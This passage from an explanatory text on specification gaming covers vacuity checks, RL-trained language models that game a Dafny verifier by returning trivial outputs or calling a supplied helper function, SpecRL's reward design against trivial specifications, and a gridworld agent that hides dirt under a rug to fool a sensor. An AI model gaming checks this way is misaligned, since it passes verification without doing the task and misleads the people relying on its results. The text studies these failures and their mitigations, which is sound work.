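| Columns × rows | Standard algorithm: states in strategy | Time | Non-conflicting: states in strategy | Time |
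|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

In this table, every strategy from the standard algorithm blocks the obstacle. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926. The non-conflicting strategy had 6,000. Most of the extra states in the table are therefore needed to do the task at all.

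The guarantee is limited because it requires only that the environment have some way to succeed. Suppose the obstacle has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. A non-conflicting robot may block the way back but leave the upper right corner open. This obstacle would then be stuck, though a more flexible one would not be. The method also covers only GR(1) specifications, and Majumdar and colleagues leave open what to do when no non-conflicting strategy exists.

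### Satisfying a condition without doing anything

A model checker is a program that determines whether every behaviour of a system satisfies a formula. Suppose an engineer checks □(r → ◇g), "every request eventually gets a grant", on a system in which a wiring fault keeps all requests from arriving. The check succeeds because there are no requests to grant. Engineers call this result vacuous, and Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann mention it as an example of how a specification can be too weak.

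A vacuity check replaces one part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and runs the model checker again. Replacing ◇g with "false" turns the formula into □¬r, "no request ever arrives". If the system satisfies this too, the grants played no part in the original result. The check takes one extra run for each part of the formula. Some tools also look for a behaviour that satisfies the formula non-vacuously, here one in which a request arrives and is granted.

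The same check exposes the server that never gives a grant. Replacing the guarantee with "false" reduces the formula to the condition that the assumption never holds. That server meets this condition, but one that answers requests does not.

A designer can test a weighted automaton by sharply lowering the weight of one transition and recomputing the optimal value. If the value stays the same, the agent can reach the optimum without relying on that transition, which is a warning if the transition represents the work the agent is supposed to do.

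Vacuity checks miss conditions that rule out some results but are too weak. For example, a program's specification might only require the number it computes to be at least 0. This condition is not vacuous, because it rules out −1, but it accepts a program that always returns 0.

### Training models to pass a verifier

Language models found this kind of weakness while learning to write verified programs. The specifications in this work describe finished computations instead of endless behaviours, but they are just as exact. They are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions on a method's inputs and postconditions on its results, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold.

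Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming exercises and tested it on 265 others. Each exercise had a description in English, a formal specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. The reward was 1 for a program that passed the verifier, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A program also received 0 if the model had changed the specification or used a command that switches off verification.

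The mean reward on the test exercises rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but some of the successful programs did very little. One exercise about packing cowbells required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another was to compute the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a helper function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called that function.

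The cowbell program is the more serious case because it gives wrong answers. The farm program would be acceptable as software, since its answers are right, but the model learns nothing from it about writing the calculation itself.

The exploits were visible in the model's output. The programs soon shrank to a few characters of added code, and later versions of the model kept producing nearly the same text. Tan inspected only the five test exercises that the training program had logged at each checkpoint, which is enough to show that the exploits occurred but not to establish what share of the 0.581 they account for.

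To remove weak specifications, Tan had another language model rate each exercise for difficulty, for how faithfully its specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of 2,334 exercises in a larger collection, 1,149 passed the filter. Tan then trained on these, first with the same model and later with a model of 30 billion parameters that could make up to four attempts and see the verifier's error messages:

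| Exercises | Model | Attempts | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 billion | 1 | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | 7 billion | 1 | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered | 30 billion | Up to 4 | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

The first two rows give the mean reward, and the last gives the share of exercises solved. The filter also removed easy exercises, and the new collection drew on more sources, so the fall after filtering does not measure how much gaming there had been. The model used for the last row was four times as large, so the later rise from 0.097 to 0.311 does not measure the benefit of error messages. Of the 90 successful test runs in the logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt, before the model had seen any error message.

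Filtering removes opportunities for gaming but leaves the incentive unchanged. If a weak specification gets through, an empty program still earns the full reward.

#### Paying for what a specification rules out

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, study the reverse task, in which the model receives a finished program and writes its specification. Verification alone is a poor reward here, because every program satisfies the postcondition "true". Huang and colleagues give four partial rewards, each available only after the previous ones:

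- 0.05 if the output contains usable Dafny code;
- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the specification;
- up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong results, in proportion to the share rejected.

An empty specification would get a reward of 0.50 for passing the verifier, while a serious attempt that compiles but can't be proved gets only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to trivial specifications, such as a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false", and to outputs in which the model changes the program or adds unproved assumptions.

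The test creates wrong results by running the program and altering its output. For a method that returns the largest element of an array, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the altered results are 14, 100 and 3. An empty array gives −1, which the test changes to 99. A specification that covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. If it also requires the result to be an element of the array, it rejects 14 and 100 too and scores 3/4.

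Huang and colleagues trained on programs from a collection of 4,663, with about 12 altered results each, and tested on 232 longer programs from another source. With eight attempts per program, a model with 7 billion parameters produced a verified specification for only 16.8% of the test programs, up from 11.2% before this training. The share of wrong results rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%.

An experiment with a smaller model shows why the order of the rewards matters. Without the reward for verification, the model rejected more wrong results than with the full method (29.4% against 22.2% on a single attempt). But fewer of its specifications passed the verifier than before training, because it had learned to satisfy the tests with specifications that the verifier could not prove.

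The altered results measure how closely a specification describes the program, which may be wrong. If a method should return the largest element but returns the smallest, a specification that records this error exactly gets the full reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot recover an intention missing from the code.

A designer of a weighted automaton can use the idea by taking behaviours that serve the purpose, altering them so that they no longer do, and computing the value of each. If an altered behaviour keeps its high value, the reward has a weakness. This test, too, covers only the failures that someone thought of.

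### Making a label true without the fact

The sprinkler made dry tomatoes look watered, so they were wrongly labeled as watered. Inclusion and vacuity checks assume the labels are correct, so they can't detect this kind of error. Detecting it requires a measurement that doesn't rely on the same label.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) deliberately builds this gap into an environment. A robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin in another cell. It can pick up dirt one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so its score rises whether the robot covers the dirt or picks it up. The intended objective counts only units that reach the bin.

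Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt had a mean sensor score of 24.0 and delivered nothing. Another, written to do the task as intended, had a mean sensor score of 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 of the 4 units. The sensor score therefore barely distinguishes the two policies, and it is slightly higher for the one that delivered nothing.

Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes of 40 steps, using only the sensor score and a shaping reward that leaves the optimum unchanged. The final policy used the rug twice, reached a sensor score of 23 and delivered nothing.

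#### Random errors and deliberate ones

Noise-tolerant reward machines are one possible repair for unreliable labels. As in *RM-VLM*, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of trusting every label. This works well against random errors. Suppose a sensor gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, independently at each step, and a cell is equally likely to be clean or dirty. After three readings of "clean", the probability that the cell is clean is

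0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 0.999

A rug over the dirt makes every reading wrong for the same reason. The calculation still gives 99.9%, so repeated readings only increase confidence in a false label. If the reward depends on this probability, the agent gains by covering the dirt.

The designer could give the machine a better model of the sensor, in which a covered cell always looks clean. A "clean" reading after the robot uses the rug would then carry no information, so the probability would not change. But this works only if the designer already knows about the rug and the machine can observe when the robot uses it.

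#### Penalising the known exploits

Osei's repair also relies on knowing the exploits. It subtracts 2 from the reward each time the agent covers dirt, and another 2 if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. In an automaton, this means adding propositions for covering and carrying, and giving the corresponding transitions negative weights.

The penalties target the gap exactly. Each unit of dirt that raises the sensor score ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so in every episode

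gain in sensor score = units delivered + units covered + units still carried

With a penalty of 1 for each of the last two, the undiscounted total would therefore equal the number of units delivered. The equation also implies that if a hard limit allows at most K penalised events, the number of units the robot delivers must be at least the gain in sensor score minus K. The robot could still satisfy that limit by leaving all the dirt alone, which would make the gain 0.

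The result was a partial success:

| Final policy | Sensor score | Units delivered | Uses of the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor score only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalties and demonstrations | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Osei reports that the second agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt, but the paper's figures contradict the claim about abandonment. They show a gain of 3, with 2 units delivered and one penalised event. The agent never used the rug, so the penalty must be for a unit it was still carrying at the end.

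Discounting is a possible explanation. Covering dirt brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2 in the same step. Picking dirt up also brings an immediate reward of 1, but the penalty for not delivering it comes only at the end of the episode. With the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts as 0.98, so picking up dirt and never delivering it can yield a higher return than leaving it alone. Applying the penalty at pick-up and reversing it on delivery would avoid this delay.

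The paper's figures for the first agent are also inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 cells that look clean, so a final score of 23 means a gain of 3, but the paper lists 2. This casts doubt on its claim to have confirmed the equation exactly on both agents, although the argument for the equation is sound.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout and reports one run of each final policy. The experiment shows that penalties combined with demonstrations can remove an exploit the designer has identified, but it doesn't test whether an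 agent would find one the designer missed.
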